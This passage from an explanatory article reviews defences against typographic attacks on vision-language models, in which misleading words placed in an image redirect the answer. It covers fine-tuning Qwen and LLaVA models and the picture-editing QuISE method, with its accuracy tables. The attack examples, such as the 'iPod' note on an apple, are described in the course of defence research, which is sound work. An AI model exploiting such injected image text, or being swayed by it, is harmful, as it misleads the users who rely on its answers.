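| Qwen3-VL-8B, object questions only | 97.9 | 98.7 | 68.5 | 60.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, mixture | 98.1 | 98.7 | 84.1 | 85.1 |

Training only on object questions made both models worse at reading, much as Dyslexify does to CLIP. With the mixture, the models resisted misleading words and read at least as well as before. A model can therefore learn to resist misleading words without becoming worse at reading, at least if it receives the question.

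The trained models did better with a misleading word than without one, which makes their scores under attack look suspiciously high. After training on object questions, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 97.9% on the original pictures and 99.5% at the hardest level of attack. The added word always names a wrong option, so the models may have learned to rule that option out instead of ignoring the word. Testing them with a word that names the right answer, or none of the options, would show which they learned.

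Waseda and colleagues also trained parts of two models separately on the mixture. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, training only the language model raised object accuracy under attack from 65.9% to 98.5%, while training only the image encoder lowered it to 62.3%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, training only the image encoder helped somewhat with the object questions but made the model worse at reading.

They conclude that deciding when to use text is mainly the language model's job. This is plausible, because the image encoder doesn't receive the question. But the language model is many times larger, so training it also gives the method more parameters to adjust. An image encoder that receives an instruction, like the one in *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception*, might also learn when to use text.

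As with Defense-Prefix, the image encoder's output stays the same, and changing how another part of the model uses that output prevents many of the errors.

### Replacing text that the question doesn't need

Training requires access to the model, which users of commercial chat models don't have. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) describes a defence that instead edits the picture based on the question.

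They first tested which changes to a misleading word help, using 600 attacked pictures and two chat models. Average accuracy was 88.9% on clean pictures and 57.1% on attacked ones. Changing only how the word looked, such as by using another font or a slight blur, raised accuracy to 64.6%, while changing or removing its meaning raised it to 86.6%. A blur that leaves the word legible therefore helps little, unlike the heavy blur that Hufe and colleagues used.

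Their method, QuISE, works as follows:

1. The chat model reads the text in the picture, and a detection program locates it.
2. The chat model picks out any text that could affect its answer to the question.
3. It approves replacement words that are related to neither the question nor the picture.
4. An editing program makes two copies of the picture with different replacements.
5. The chat model answers the question for both copies. If the answers agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer for the original picture.

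Suppose someone asks which fruit is in the photograph of the apple with the "iPod" note. The two copies might have "theory" and "custom" on the note, and the answer for both should be "apple". If they ask what the note says, the model gives different answers for the two copies, so QuISE returns the original answer, "iPod".

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked pictures. In the table, "errors repaired" is the share of attack-caused errors that QuISE corrected, and "answers spoiled" is the share of answers that were correct despite the attack but that QuISE made wrong. All figures are percentages.

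| Chat model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Errors repaired | Answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8 | 78.0 | 73.9 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 43.8 | 73.3 | 75.0 | 0.5 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 33.2 | 63.4 | 70.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 85.8 | 67.9 | 0.8 |

More than half of the pictures come from a collection in which a chat model wrote the misleading text, and these attacks are much harder to resist than sticky notes. On the handwritten SCAM photographs, GPT-4.1-mini was right 99.1% of the time without a defence. The tested models are either small or from 2025, so the figures don't describe the strongest current ones.

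For comparison, Lu and colleagues ran Dyslexify on a CLIP ViT-B/16 with the same pictures. It repaired 57.9% of the errors and raised accuracy on the handwritten SCAM photographs from 70% to 89%. Defense-Prefix repaired 39.3% on a different CLIP model. The three methods protect different models, so these numbers don't show which is best.

QuISE doesn't fully preserve reading either. With QuISE, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept only about 80% of its original score on 1,000 questions that require reading text in clean pictures. QuISE changes an answer only when the model gives the same answer for both edited copies, so the loss must come from cases where that shared answer was worse. For example, the model might guess a shop's name from the goods in its window. Using a single edited copy preserved just 40% of the score. Requiring the same answer for three copies preserved 83%, but it repaired slightly fewer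 errors and needed one more edited picture and one more answer from the model.
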